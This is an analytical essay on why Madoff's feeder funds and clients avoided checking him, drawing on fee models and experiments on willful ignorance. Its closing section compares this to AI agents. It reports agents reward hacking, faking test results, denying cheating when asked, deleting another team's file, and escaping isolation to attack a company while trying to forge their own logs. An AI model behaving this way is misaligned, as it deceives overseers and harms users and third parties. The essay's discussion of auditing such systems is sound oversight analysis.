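Reiko Nahum, whose firm checked hedge funds' operations, wrote in The Hedge Fund Journal's *Implications for hedge funds in 2009* (2009) that investors who were allowed to invest with Madoff "considered it a privilege". According to the Massachusetts regulators, Madoff had long limited how much Fairfield could invest. Clients who believe that places are scarce will hesitate to do anything that might lose them theirs. In the words of Roxanne Martino of Harris Alternatives, "they didn't want to rock the boat".

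Picard alleges that Fairfield used this scarcity to deflect a question. In the summer of 2003, a Swiss investor worried that Fairfield had moved Sentry's management to Bermuda to help Madoff avoid the SEC's attention. Tucker turned the conversation to the investor's wish for more capacity.

Places with Madoff were less scarce than they seemed. Sentry's assets grew from $1.7 billion at the end of 1998 to $7.1 billion at the end of 2007, through both reported gains and new deposits. Fairfield visited the advisory firm Greycourt around 2007 and said it had access to a range of managers, but Greycourt's chairman recalled that Fairfield pitched only Madoff. Hirsch's consulting firm refused to invest with any manager who promoted exclusivity.

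After the collapse, press reports said that Madoff had threatened to drop clients who asked too many questions. These reports rely on memories of private conversations, so they are hard to check. Emails from the time show that some people at Fairfield feared upsetting him. In July 2002 they discussed sending a messenger to BLMIS every day for trade confirmations, so they would be less "clueless" about the trading. Tucker replied, "they will not be happy; let's not even ask." In June 2004 Robert Blum, then the chief operating officer, warned that something they had discussed would probably be the end of Greenwich Sentry, because "Bernie has made his feelings clear". Hirsch connects this email with the move to Bermuda, but the passage she quotes does not show which step Blum feared.

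Fairfield did sometimes ask, and Madoff did not drop it as a client. In 2003 Vijayvergiya wanted electronic access to the accounts, as Fairfield had with other brokers. Blum told him they had already tried and Madoff's firm was unwilling. Vijayvergiya raised it again in 2005 with DiPascali, who promised to talk to his technical staff. Fairfield reportedly got some month-end files but never real-time access. It stayed with Madoff anyway, and in 2008 it sent him more than 40 questions.

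These requests carried little risk of a break with Madoff because he could refuse them or answer with a lie. Moving the securities to a separate custodian would have exposed him, and he refused when banks insisted on it. The risk was therefore greatest for the requests that would have shown whether he was running a fraud.

Madoff could not easily have expelled Fairfield, though. In 2008 he would have had to pay back about $7 billion, more than his bank account held even at its peak. An honest Madoff could have carried out the threat by selling the shares. Fairfield could have learned something by testing the threat, but it would have risked its income if he was honest.

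Madoff could easily have expelled a small client for asking questions, but the client would have left with the full balance, including the invented profits. One investor told Barron's in 2001 that Madoff could not explain why the account was up or down in a particular month, so "I pulled the money out." In 1995 Hirsch wrote to Merkin on behalf of a client whose money he managed, asking for documents and the names of his fund's auditor and custodian. Merkin sent nothing before they met and told her little at the meeting, and she advised the client to withdraw.

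Friendship may have made it awkward for Fairfield's partners to ask Madoff to prove that he was not a thief, whatever fees were at stake. According to Picard, they called Madoff "Uncle Bernie", and Piedrahita entertained him on his yacht. Tucker met Madoff at least 44 times between 1997 and 2008.

### A one-year model

A simple model can separate what someone would lose by offending Madoff from what they would lose by learning the truth. Suppose a person with a stake in Madoff's accounts must decide whether to ask for proof this year. Let F be the yearly income from staying and q the chance that Madoff is a fraud. If he is, h is the chance that the fraud collapses this year and K is the loss if it does. If he is honest, a is the chance that he takes offense when asked for proof and ends the relationship.

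Suppose asking always reveals a fraud, and anyone who finds one leaves at once, with no income and no loss. Someone who asks then earns F only if Madoff is honest and does not take offense, so asking is worth (1 − q)(1 − a)F on average. Someone who stays silent collects F but risks a collapse, so silence is worth F − qhK on average.

Take q = 0.2, h = 0.1 and a = 0.3. The manager earns the $210 million worked out above and would lose $1 billion in a collapse. The client has $10 million with Madoff and earns 4% a year more there than elsewhere. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody at Fairfield is known to have done such a calculation.

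| | Manager | Client |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income from staying (F) | $210 million | $0.4 million |
| Loss in a collapse (K) | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Value of silence | $190 million | $0.20 million |
| Value of asking | about $118 million | $0.224 million |
| Value of asking if Madoff never takes offense (a = 0) | $168 million | $0.32 million |

The manager does better by staying silent and the client does slightly better by asking, even though they agree on the chance of fraud. Staying silent is the better choice when F/K, yearly income as a share of the possible loss, is greater than qh/(q + a − qa), which is about 4.5% here. F/K is 21% for the manager and 4% for the client.

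The last row of the table shows that the manager would stay silent even with no risk of offending Madoff. When a is zero, the rule reduces to comparing F with hK. The manager's degree of suspicion, q, drops out because asking makes a difference only if Madoff is a fraud, and in that case it ends both the fees and the risk of loss. One year's fees of $210 million exceed the expected loss of $100 million from a 10% chance of losing $1 billion.

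Fairfield could have asked without telling Madoff. It already dealt with many of the banks large enough to sell him options, including UBS, Deutsche Bank and JPMorgan. Vijayvergiya's notebook for a 2005 meeting with a JPMorgan executive included the question of whether Madoff traded any options through the bank. Staff at HSBC, RBS and Citigroup asked Fairfield who the dealers were, and Hirsch argues they would not have needed to ask if their own banks were selling the options. One department of a large bank may not know what another is trading, but Fairfield could have asked the staff it dealt with to find out.

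The threat of expulsion matters more to the client. Without it, asking is worth much more than silence, but silence becomes the better choice if the client thinks the chance of expulsion is above 37.5%. Madoff's reputation for dropping people would therefore have been most effective at discouraging questions from clients with a real interest in the truth.

The client's choice also depends on the time period. Over ten years at the same odds, the client would expect about $2.42 million from staying silent and $2.24 million from asking once at the start. Silence has the higher expected value because the client would lose ten years of income if the question offended Madoff, whereas a fraud could collapse only once.

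The manager's loss was probably less than $1 billion, which makes staying silent look even better. That estimate is close to the $919 million in fees that Sentry demanded back, but so far Fairfield's side has paid $50.25 million to settle the investors' class action and agreed to pay $8 million to clients in Massachusetts, according to InvestmentNews' *Fairfield Greenwich to pay $8M to clients burned by Madoff scam*. Picard's suit may add to that.

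If the manager also counts clients' losses, $7 billion is at stake instead of $1 billion. Silence is then worth $70 million, while asking is still worth about $118 million. The manager makes the wrong choice because clients bear most of the loss.

The model's most important omission is the manager's legal duty. The law requires a fund manager, as a fiduciary, to put clients' interests first and not to trade their safety against fees. Hirsch goes further and says a fiduciary should assume a suspicion is true until it is disproved. The model also omits the risk of prison for a manager who is almost certain of fraud and keeps collecting fees.

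Concern for reputation could have encouraged or discouraged asking. A manager who exposed Madoff might have become famous for it, and one who left quietly might have kept the rest of the business. In 2007 Fairfield earned about $91 million from its other funds, and that income would also suffer if Madoff's firm collapsed. But a manager who asked and found nothing wrong would have annoyed Madoff and gained little.

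The law also made leaving less safe for clients than the model assumes. The Hedge Fund Journal noted that after the collapse of Bayou, an earlier hedge-fund fraud, courts had required investors to return even their principal if there was evidence that they had withdrawn out of suspicion. A client who asked, discovered the fraud and took the money out might have had to give it back to the other victims.

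The model also overstates the value of asking, since it assumes that any question reveals a fraud. Fairfield asked Madoff's office about the options dealers and got a false answer, so only an outside check would have worked as the model assumes. On the other hand, the model treats losing a dollar as no worse than missing a dollar of gains. A client with half of a family's savings in Sentry should fear a collapse much more than a missed gain of the same size, and would have a stronger reason to ask.

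### Why clients left the questions to someone else

A client with $10 million in Sentry was already paying Fairfield about $300,000 a year at the rates above, and would reasonably have expected that to cover a check on whether the securities existed. Hiring another firm to make the same check would have meant paying for it twice.

The cost of a check also depends little on the size of the investment. In the model, asking is worth $24,000 more than silence to the client with $10 million, and that $24,000 would buy about 45 hours of Hirsch's time at $535 an hour. Sentry accepted investments as small as $100,000 in its early years. For a client who invested that amount, the advantage is $240, so even one hour of a consultant's time would cost too much. Clients could have shared the bill, but each would have gained by waiting for someone else to pay.

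Clients who asked Fairfield often got little back. Picard alleges that in March 2003 an investor requested a monthly breakdown of results from the shares, options and cash. Blum refused, because even a blurred summary would reveal Madoff's trading and "Bernie probably wouldn't like that". Daniel Lipton, the chief financial officer, said he sometimes told the sales staff that clients were welcome to come in and read the statements. Picard calls this a way of putting clients off, since few would make the trip. That may be unfair to Lipton, because the offer was real and a skilled visitor could have found the impossible trades. But clients who accepted it would have had to do the checking they had paid Fairfield to do.

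Many clients also judged Madoff by the people who recommended him. Hirsch quotes a 1999 chapter in which Martino warned against the "halo effect" of a well-known investor's choice, because that investor might not have made any checks at all. Suppose one careful check would catch a fraud half the time. If five acquaintances each made their own check, a fraud would have about a 3% chance of getting past them all. If all five relied on the same check, the chance would be 50%, but someone who heard their five recommendations might not be able to tell which had happened.

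Fairfield's sales network encouraged this kind of trust. Four of Noel's sons-in-law, who all worked in finance, joined the firm. Piedrahita had contacts in Latin America and Europe, Yanko della Schiava raised money in southern Europe, Philip Toub worked on Brazil and the Middle East, and Matthew Brown handled marketing from New York. Picard presents these appointments as a way of using family contacts and keeping the firm insular. Many honest family firms work the same way, but a client who came through a friend or relative had a personal reason to trust the firm and would have found it harder to demand proof. Fraud investigators call schemes that spread through a community whose members vouch for each other "affinity fraud". Madoff's money also came through such channels, including Merkin's charitable boards.

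Large investors had a different reason not to look closely. Union Bancaire Privée, a Swiss private bank, had about $700 million in vehicles linked to Madoff, spread over half of its 22 funds of hedge funds. It oversaw about $56 billion in hedge-fund investments, so the Madoff money was 1.25% of the total. Spreading the money protected its clients from ruin but left each of them with little to gain from investigating one manager. Some investors did not have that protection. Russell Kamp, chief executive of the investment firm Invesco, told Institutional Investor that he could not understand why anyone would put 50% of their assets with one manager.

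Other clients did not know Madoff was involved, so they did not know to ask about him. New York University, which reportedly lost $10.5 million, sued Merkin, saying that he had never told it the money was going to Madoff. Ascot's offering memorandum stated that Merkin alone made all decisions about managing its capital.

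## Can people avoid knowing what they have reason to suspect?

A manager with good reason to stay silent may still find it hard to stay ignorant. Fairfield's staff received Madoff's paperwork every month, and their clients kept asking about it. Economists and psychologists have studied how people avoid unwelcome information, mostly in small experiments, and disagree about how much of the avoidance is deliberate.

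### Five states of mind

Someone who dealt with Madoff for years and raised no alarm could have been in any of five states of mind.

| State | What the person thinks | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| No suspicion | Madoff is a gifted trader | Investors who revered him when Arvedlund met them |
| Suspicion of something else | Madoff is front-running | Many of the professionals Ocrant interviewed |
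| Unexamined unease | Something is odd, and I have not worked out what | Lipton in 2002, when he wrote "Just gotta have faith" |
| Deliberate avoidance | The answer may be bad, so I would rather not get it | One reading of Vijayvergiya after Berman's question in June 2008 |
| Knowledge | There are no trades | Frank DiPascali |

People can move from one state to another, so a single label for 18 years is probably wrong for most of Fairfield's staff.

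Knowledge of a fraud is the state of mind outsiders have the best chance of recognizing, because taking part leaves evidence, such as the false records DiPascali had to produce. Outsiders can also recognize suspicion of something other than the fraud, because people guard against the danger they have in mind. Renaissance's staff, for example, worried about what regulators might do to Madoff and cut their stake.

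Unease and deliberate avoidance are hard to tell apart because in both cases the investor doesn't ask. Only the avoider has decided not to ask, and few people write down such a decision. To find willful blindness, courts need evidence of that decision and of a belief that fraud was highly probable. Experimenters can detect avoidance more easily by offering people the information for free and counting how many decline it.

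### Turning down a free answer

In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) asked volunteers to choose between two payments. Option A gave the chooser $6 and option B gave $5. In the basic version, the chooser could see that A gave a second, anonymous player $1 and B gave that player $5. Of the choosers, 74% gave up a dollar so that the other player could have four more.

In another version, the screen did not show the second player's payments. They were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped between the two options, in which case A was better for both players. The chooser could click a button to see them. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, a review by Grossman and Hua (2025), reports that 44% chose without clicking. Among choosers whose interests conflicted with the other player's, only 37% picked the generous option, half the share in the basic version.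 Everyone in that group who had not clicked took the $6, while three-quarters of those who had clicked gave up a dollar to pick the generous option.

Some volunteers may have stayed ignorant only because they disliked the extra click. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Larson and Capra (2009) replaced the button with two folders, one labeled as revealing the other player's payments and one labeled as not revealing them, so that staying ignorant took as much effort as looking. They also paid in cash from envelopes so that the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. About 53% opened the folder that kept them ignorant, and generous choices fell from 78% to 22%.

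However, only half of the 54 students Larson and Capra recruited made the choices. Of those who looked and found a conflict, 60% took the extra dollar anyway, compared with 25% in the original experiment. With so few people the difference could be chance, but some people will take the money even when they know what it costs someone else.

Later experiments have mostly found the same pattern. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 56 comparisons covering 6,531 participants. About 40% avoided information they could easily have had, and people made altruistic choices 15.6 percentage points less often when they could avoid the information than when they were given it. The share who avoided information ranged from 16% to 73% in 14 studies that Grossman and Hua compared.

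Grossman and Hua list four attempts that found no effect: a Norwegian sample, a study of donations and two experiments built on trust between the players. The trust experiments are the most relevant to fund managers, whose clients trust them with their money. If people are less willing to use ignorance as an excuse against someone who has trusted them, the usual 40% is too high for Fairfield. A related study, of how flexibly people apply their moral standards, also failed to replicate in 2024, according to *Moral Hypocrisy*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications.

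### How much of it is deliberate?

In the original experiment, 44% of people avoided the answer, but only 26% took the $6 when they could see the harm. Some people may have avoided the answer so they could be selfish with a clear conscience. Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, pointed out that people could also have skipped the button because they were lazy, confused or not paying attention.

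To measure this, Exley and Kessler ran the same game but gave the chooser's payment to a third person, so the chooser had no selfish choice to hide from. If people avoided the answer only to protect their self-image, nobody should have avoided it in this version. Among 222 undergraduates, avoidance fell from 62% to 41%, a drop of about a third. In three larger online studies, the share they could attribute to self-image was between 19% and 24%. The published article, *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* (2023), drew on 6,421 people and reached the same conclusion.

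Exley and Kessler then tried to find out what caused the rest of the ignorance. In one version, the chooser's own payment was the same whatever they did, so looking could only help them benefit the other player. Still, 47% did not look. When people first had to answer a separate question about whether they wanted to look, only 25% declined, so requiring an explicit choice removed nearly half of the ignorance.

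Nobody at Fairfield had to decide against phoning Deutsche Bank about Madoff's options, because the call would not happen if everyone simply got on with their work. When not looking is the default, many people don't look, for no particular reason. But the default can also serve as an excuse. Grossman and Hua report that people readily click to override it when ignorance would not help them justify a selfish choice.

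People can also get others to keep them ignorant. In an experiment that Grossman and Hua describe, Soraperra and colleagues set up a market of advisers who knew how each choice would affect the other player. Choosers who did not want to know this went to advisers who withheld it. Tucker told Berman to leave commentary out of his monthly reports, and this had a similar effect, whatever Tucker's reason.

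### Looking away from one's own losses

In these games, ignorance harms someone else, whereas Madoff's investors risked their own money and so had a strong reason to look. Yet people also avoid bad news about their own finances. In *The ostrich effect*, Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009) examined how often investors logged in to their accounts. Among Swedes with a state pension account, a 1% rise in the stock market brought 120 to 140 extra logins a day, just over 1% of the average. At Vanguard, a large US fund company, the same rise brought 18,000 to 23,000 extra logins, or 5% to 6%.

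The Swedish result is weak, because it was only marginally significant in one of the two calculations. Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues later found in *Financial Attention* (2016) that logins fell by 9.5% after market declines. But researchers using other data have found that people check more after daily falls as well, even on weekends, when they cannot trade.

Karlsson and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which an investor has already had some news, such as a fall in the market index, and can learn the exact value of her holdings now or wait. Looking makes the news affect her more strongly, by a proportion α, but also helps her get used to it. If she does not look, a share θ of the news will still feel new later. For an investor who is indifferent to risk, the emotional benefit of looking now is proportional to (α − θ)p, where p is the news so far, positive or negative.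 When α is greater than θ, she gains by looking after good news and by waiting after bad news.

Suppose α is 0.5, θ is 0.2 and the news is a loss of 10. Looking now lowers an investor's comfort by 3, so she will look only if she expects to save more than 3 by acting on what she learns. This limits how far the ostrich effect can explain the behavior of Madoff's investors. Someone checking an ordinary portfolio after a bad week can do little about the loss, but an investor who discovered Madoff's fraud in time could have saved the whole balance.

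Madoff's clients saw almost nothing but gains on their statements, and the bad news came from articles and rumors. *Attention Utility* (Quispe-Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues, 2025) found that investors pay disproportionate attention to good news they already know about their shares. So Madoff's clients probably enjoyed reading their statements. They may have felt they were watching their money closely, although Madoff had invented what they were reading.

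Loewenstein also studied a similar bias among auditors with Max Bazerman and Don Moore. In one experiment, they asked professional auditors to judge the same ambiguous accounts. Some imagined that the company had hired them, and others imagined working for an outside party. The first group was more likely to approve the accounts. Bazerman and his colleagues argued that most bad audits come from this kind of unconscious bias toward the client, which can affect honest people too.

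The auditors only imagined the client and had no fees at stake, so the experiment probably understates the influence of a real relationship. It also depended on accounts that an honest person could read either way. Much of what Fairfield saw was ambiguous, including the steady returns and the time Madoff spent in cash. But a bias in weighing evidence does not explain why nobody followed up a sale of Oracle shares above the day's highest price, which was not ambiguous.

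### From a six-dollar game to an 18-year relationship

The players in these games usually risk a dollar or less to help a stranger. Simply Psychology's *Choosing Not to Know May Undermine Altruism* gives their typical age as 22 to 38. They know the two possible answers, how likely each is, and that the answer they get will be true. Fairfield's partners had no such list of possibilities, and Madoff's office gave them a false answer when they asked about the options dealers. The games also leave out the friendship and fear of offending Madoff that made questions awkward.

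The largest difference between the experiments and Fairfield's case is time. A player makes one decision in a few minutes, but Fairfield could have phoned a bank in any month for 18 years. If people overlooked the chance purely at random, as 45% of players do, they would miss 12 monthly chances in a row only about once in 14,000 tries. Failing to call for so long therefore needs another explanation. It could be habit, because a call that nobody made last month seems no more urgent this month, or it could be a motive for not asking. The experiments cannot show which becomes stronger over the years, since none lasts that long.

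Reminders help to distinguish inattention from deliberate avoidance. Inattention is a plausible reason for not thinking of a check, but a poor one for Fairfield leaving Citco's questions unanswered for nine months while Citco sent more than ten reminders. Someone at Fairfield must have read at least some of the reminders, and can hardly have failed to notice the questions. That person could have been embarrassed or afraid of Madoff without suspecting a fraud.

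### How denial spreads through a group

People at Fairfield worked together, so it matters how one person's denial affects another's. The economist Roland Bénabou models this in *Groupthink* (2013). In his model, colleagues in a joint venture all receive the same news about it, good or bad. Each of them can accept bad news or put it out of mind and remember it as good. Each then decides whether to carry on with the venture, and feels hope or dread about the result they expect until it arrives.

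Each person's result is θ[αe + (1 − α)E], where θ is the value of the venture, e is 1 for someone who carries on and 0 for someone who stops, and E is the average of the colleagues' choices. α is the share of the result that depends on the person's own choice. When θ is negative, each person who carries on lowers the others' results.

Suppose θ is 10 if the news is good and −10 if it is bad, and the chance of good news is 80%. A person's own choice counts for 20% of the result, and the effort of carrying on counts as a loss of 1. Hope or dread is worth a quarter of the result the person expects. Bad news arrives, and one partner decides how to take it.

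| | Partner accepts the news | Partner denies it |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues accept it | 0 | −0.5 |
| Colleagues deny it | −10 | −9.5 |

If everybody accepts the news, they all stop and lose nothing. If only one partner denies it, he carries on, using 1 in effort and losing another 2. He gains 2.5 in hope from confidently expecting a result of 10, so he ends up at −0.5, worse off than if he had accepted the news.

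If his colleagues deny the news, they carry on and he loses 8 from that whatever he does. If he accepts the news, dread adds 2, for a total of −10. If he joins them in denial, he loses 10 rather than 8, plus 1 in effort. He knows he tends to forget bad news, so even when he remembers none, he still relies on the original 80% odds. He therefore expects a result of 6, which gives him 1.5 in hope and brings his total to −9.5.

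So the partner does better by matching his colleagues, whether they accept the truth or deny it. Either state can last, though everyone is much worse off in denial. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle. Without persuading the partner of anything, his colleagues' denial makes the truth worse for him, which gives him more reason to look away from it.

The effect reverses if carrying on helps the others in bad times, as when a bank's staff keep making safe loans in a mild recession. The colleagues' optimism then makes the bad news less bad, so a partner finds it easier to face. The trap also arises only when people depend heavily on each other. With the numbers above, both states can last only if colleagues' choices account for more than 40% of each person's result. Bénabou concludes that denial spreads most easily in close groups with few ways out. When leaders affect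 their subordinates more than the reverse, the subordinates tend to adopt the leaders' view.

Fairfield's employees fit this description fairly well. Vijayvergiya's job, pension and reputation depended on Sentry, but the founding partners decided whether to keep selling it. If he had accepted that the money might be gone while they kept selling it, he would have faced a disaster he had little power to stop. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, a philosophy paper, makes the related point that a person can keep a biased belief much more easily when all their peers share it.

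Sentry's outside investors were in a different position because they could withdraw. A Ponzi scheme pays early withdrawals with other investors' money, so an investor who can leave benefits from the others' denial. By Bénabou's reasoning, such an investor should find it easier to face bad news. JPMorgan's traders did so in October 2008, when they sold most of the bank's holdings within weeks of the analyst's memo.

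Bénabou's model fits Fairfield less well on how the news arrived. In the model, colleagues all receive the same clear signal, but Fairfield's warnings were scattered among several people, who may have missed the truth without being in denial.

The model shows that denial could spread this way, and Bénabou supports it with case studies rather than a direct test. The best one to compare with Fairfield comes from Cheng and colleagues, who studied how mid-level managers in the mortgage-securities business bought and sold their own homes. The managers were more likely than lawyers and financial analysts outside the business to buy a house at the peak of the US housing bubble, and slower to sell when prices began to fall. They evidently believed what their industry was telling its customers.

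### What Madoff said about it

Madoff addressed this question in 2011, in interviews by email and in prison with Diana Henriques, a New York Times reporter writing a book about him. According to CTV News' *Madoff claims banks complicit in vast Ponzi scheme*, he said of the banks and hedge funds he dealt with, "They had to know." He described their attitude as "If you're doing something wrong, we don't want to know," but named no institution.

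The two remarks describe different states of mind, because people who already know about a fraud can no longer avoid finding out. Madoff may have meant that the people he was describing knew something was wrong but not what it was, which would also be true of everyone who suspected front-running.

Madoff was also a practiced liar with reasons to spread the blame. ABA Journal's *In Prison Interview, Madoff Accuses Banks and Hedge Funds of ‘Willful Blindness’* notes that he had originally claimed to be the only person involved. In the same interview, he said his family had not known about his crimes, according to ABC7's *Madoff says banks were 'complicit' in scheme*. He was therefore blaming institutions he owed nothing while clearing the people he most wanted to protect. Henriques later told Knowledge at Wharton that he may have talked to her because she had known him when Wall Street respected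 him.

CJR's *Madoff's Maddening Jailhouse Interview* (2011) noted that Madoff's claim matched what Picard, the trustee, was saying about JPMorgan. The agreement adds little because Madoff's account was not independent. He cited emails and messages that lawsuits had made public, in which bankers expressed doubts about his results.

Madoff knew firsthand what the feeders asked him, what he showed them and which subjects they dropped, and his account of those points would have been valuable if he had given names and dates. He could not know what they thought. His conduct during the fraud is better evidence of what he believed they knew, since he would hardly have needed DiPascali's carefully faked records for people who already knew about the fraud.

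### Does avoiding a question mean knowing the answer?

Some people argue that avoidance requires a fair idea of the answer, since otherwise nobody would know which question to avoid. On this view, a manager who never phones a bank about Madoff's options has already half concluded that the options do not exist. Others think a bias in attention is enough to explain avoidance. People linger over pleasant news and put off awkward tasks, and they can do both for years without thinking that they are avoiding something.

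Bénabou reports experiments that support the idea that people can avoid information even when they have a fair idea of what it would show. Participants received several rounds of feedback about how their IQ scores ranked against others', and afterward a significant share of them paid money to avoid learning their exact score. Fairfield's questions also followed a suspicious pattern. It sent them to Madoff's office, and there is no sign that it asked any dealer who could have contradicted him.

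That pattern has an innocent explanation too, because asking an outsider was also the step most likely to offend Madoff. The case for biased attention has some support from Exley and Kessler's finding that most avoidance in the game continued when nobody had a selfish reason for it, and from Choi and Lou's study of mutual fund managers, which Bénabou summarizes. The managers traded more confidently after a year of beating the market, but not less confidently after a year of trailing it. A manager can take credit for good results and explain away bad ones without noticing that he judges them differently.

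The original clicking game shows that both sides claim too much. The two versions were equally likely, so players who refused to click knew only that the answer might be unwelcome. Deliberate avoidance therefore doesn't require someone to have half concluded anything, but it does require awareness that a particular answer might be bad, which a generally inattentive person lacks. Many people who deliberately avoid an answer would not meet the legal definition of willful blindness, because they never thought the bad answer highly probable.

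People who kept their own families' money with Madoff are harder to explain. They stood to lose the money themselves, so ignorance as an excuse for selfishness cannot explain their decision. Staying would seem senseless if they strongly suspected a Ponzi scheme, but it could make sense even with a fairly serious suspicion. The client in the cost-of-asking model, who earned 4% a year more with Madoff than elsewhere, does better on average by staying until the chance of fraud reaches 40%. The limit is lower for a family that could not bear the loss.

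This reasoning cannot explain the late investments by Noel's family and the Tuckers, if the defendants' figures are right. Investors were rushing for cash that autumn, and anyone who took the possibility of a Ponzi scheme seriously would have expected it to collapse soon. The two founders were therefore probably not avoiding confirmation of something they half suspected. Biased attention fits their behavior better, because they had received good statements and prompt payments for 18 years, and other people mostly dealt with the awkward questions.

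Employees elsewhere have made the same mistake with more information than most investors had. Bénabou notes that Enron's staff had an average of 58% of their pension portfolios in company shares and could have sold at almost any point, but most never did. Employees of the investment bank Bear Stearns held about 30% of its stock until the end. Some employees may have felt social pressure to hold on, and few had seen evidence of trouble that they needed to deny. But Bear Stearns's bankers knew how to diversify, and they lost their savings along with their jobs.

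Saul Katz, the Mets owner, heard opposite opinions of Madoff from two people at the hedge-fund firm he had helped found, according to their testimony. He could stay invested without avoiding the question, just by giving more weight to the opinion he preferred, as the auditors in Bazerman's experiment did with ambiguous accounts.

Vijayvergiya is the hardest of these people to classify. He left his savings with Madoff after June 2008 although Berman's question about the funds was in his own notes, so inattention does not explain his decision well. Knowledge of the fraud doesn't explain it either, since he didn't try to sell until December. He may have feared the answer, or he may have honestly believed that Berman was being overcautious. His notes do not show which.

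A record of someone considering an outside check and giving a reason for dropping it would help to show whether they were avoiding knowledge. The closest example in Fairfield's files is Tucker's "let's not even ask", but he was turning down a daily messenger who would only have brought back more of Madoff's own paperwork.

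## Could a trusted and profitable AI system go unquestioned in the same way?

The Madoff case suggests five conditions that help a bad product go unquestioned. Madoff's results were smooth, and his clients could not reproduce them. Every check on him ran through his own firm. The feeder funds earned more as they brought in more money. Anyone who pressed him risked losing access or income. People accepted approval from respected figures and regulators in place of checks that nobody had made. Companies that build, resell or depend on artificial intelligence (AI) systems in 2026 meet some of these conditions, though not to the same degree.

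Madoff knew that his trades did not exist, but an AI product can mislead its buyers without anyone lying, because the system may report that it has finished a task it has not done properly. Such a report is the nearest equivalent of a false account statement. Developers, the firms that resell their systems, and users might all prefer not to ask about it.

### How often AI agents cheat

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running programs, with little supervision. Developers train agents partly by rewarding work that passes an automated check, so an agent can learn to pass the check without doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking or cheating, though "cheating" here does not imply intent.

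On 1 December 2026 the security firm Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. The cheating test runs each agent several times through 25 scenarios in 11 settings. Faisal (2026) explained in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that an agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

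| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Each score is a rough estimate. Claude Opus 5.5's could plausibly be between 1.2% and 7.8%, so the order of the models near the top is uncertain. Chance cannot explain the gap between the top and the bottom, though. Gray Swan also wrote the scenarios, and cheating may be more or less common in everyday work.

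A buyer can look up these rates before paying, which no investor could do with Madoff. But a user can't learn from them which of last week's tasks the agent faked. User complaints are a poor guide to that too. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving agents, sorted by a language model. Of these, 622 are about destructive actions and only 45 are about tampering with tests. The count for tampering may be low only because users rarely catch it. A successfully faked test looks like a pass, while a deleted file is easy to notice.

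### Why users check a reliable system less

Users have a sensible reason to stop checking as a system improves. Suppose checking a finished task takes $5 of someone's time, and a cheat that gets through costs $200. Checking pays only if the system cheats in more than 2.5% of tasks. If it cheats in 8% of 1,000 tasks, the user checks them all for $5,000 and catches all 80 cheats. If it cheats in 0.8%, the user checks nothing and loses $1,600 to the eight cheats that get through. The user loses less money with the better system, even though more cheats get through.

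The user's decision about when to stop checking the AI is a good one as long as the user bears the harm from any cheating. If the AI fakes a security test for software that the user sells, customers bear much of the harm, and the user stops checking too early. Fairfield's clients were in the same position as these customers, since they bore much of the loss when Fairfield did not check Madoff closely enough.

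Large users can cheaply check a random sample of an AI system's work. If the system cheats on 0.8% of tasks, a user who checks one task in 20 has about a 33% chance of finding at least one cheat in 1,000 tasks and a 98% chance in 10,000. The larger sample costs $2,500. A small firm might see nothing wrong for years, like a small investor in Sentry who could not afford a consultant. These costs are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the cost of a check doesn't depend on how good the system is.

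### Vague instructions

A user may also prefer not to know how an agent gets its results. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people delegate tasks in which cheating paid to a machine. In one task, participants saw a die roll and could gain by having a higher number reported. Some chose the data that trained the machine and others set a general goal somewhere between honesty and profit, so neither group had to tell the machine to lie.

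Requests for cheating rose under both of these methods, whether people chose to delegate or had to, so dishonest people choosing to use a machine cannot fully explain the increase. When participants could write their own instructions, one told the machine to do the right thing and added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad", according to Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025).

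Machines were far more likely than human assistants to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Task-specific prohibitions reduced this but usually did not eliminate it. People did not always ask machines to cheat more than they asked human assistants, so how vague the instruction is seems to matter as much as whether a machine receives it.

The die-rolling experiment adds to the laboratory work on strategic ignorance, in which people had to decline an answer they were offered. A manager who tells an AI agent to get the tests passing by Friday has no answer to decline, because the agent returns passing tests without explaining how it got them. But the participants in the experiment knew the true number, so they could not have been as unsure as that manager about what they were getting.

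### Asking the system about itself

Fairfield took its questions about options to Madoff's office. Likewise, an AI user's easiest check is to ask the agent itself whether it did the work properly. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested how well that works by giving five leading models cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when the testers asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

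Reading the record of the agent's actions is better, provided the agent cannot alter the record. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation during a cybersecurity test found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the attack grew out of efforts to fool the test's automatic scorer. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had solved the task, so they looked for ways to forge, edit or delete their own records. Some of the forgery techniques worked in trials.

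An investigator who relied on records like these would be in the same position as the fund administrators who compared Madoff's trade confirmations with his statements. Developers can avoid this by keeping the records on computers that the agents cannot reach, just as a separate custodian would have kept the shares.

METR's investigators still figured out what had happened, partly by reading the reasoning that the agents wrote down as they worked, a kind of record that no investor had of Madoff.

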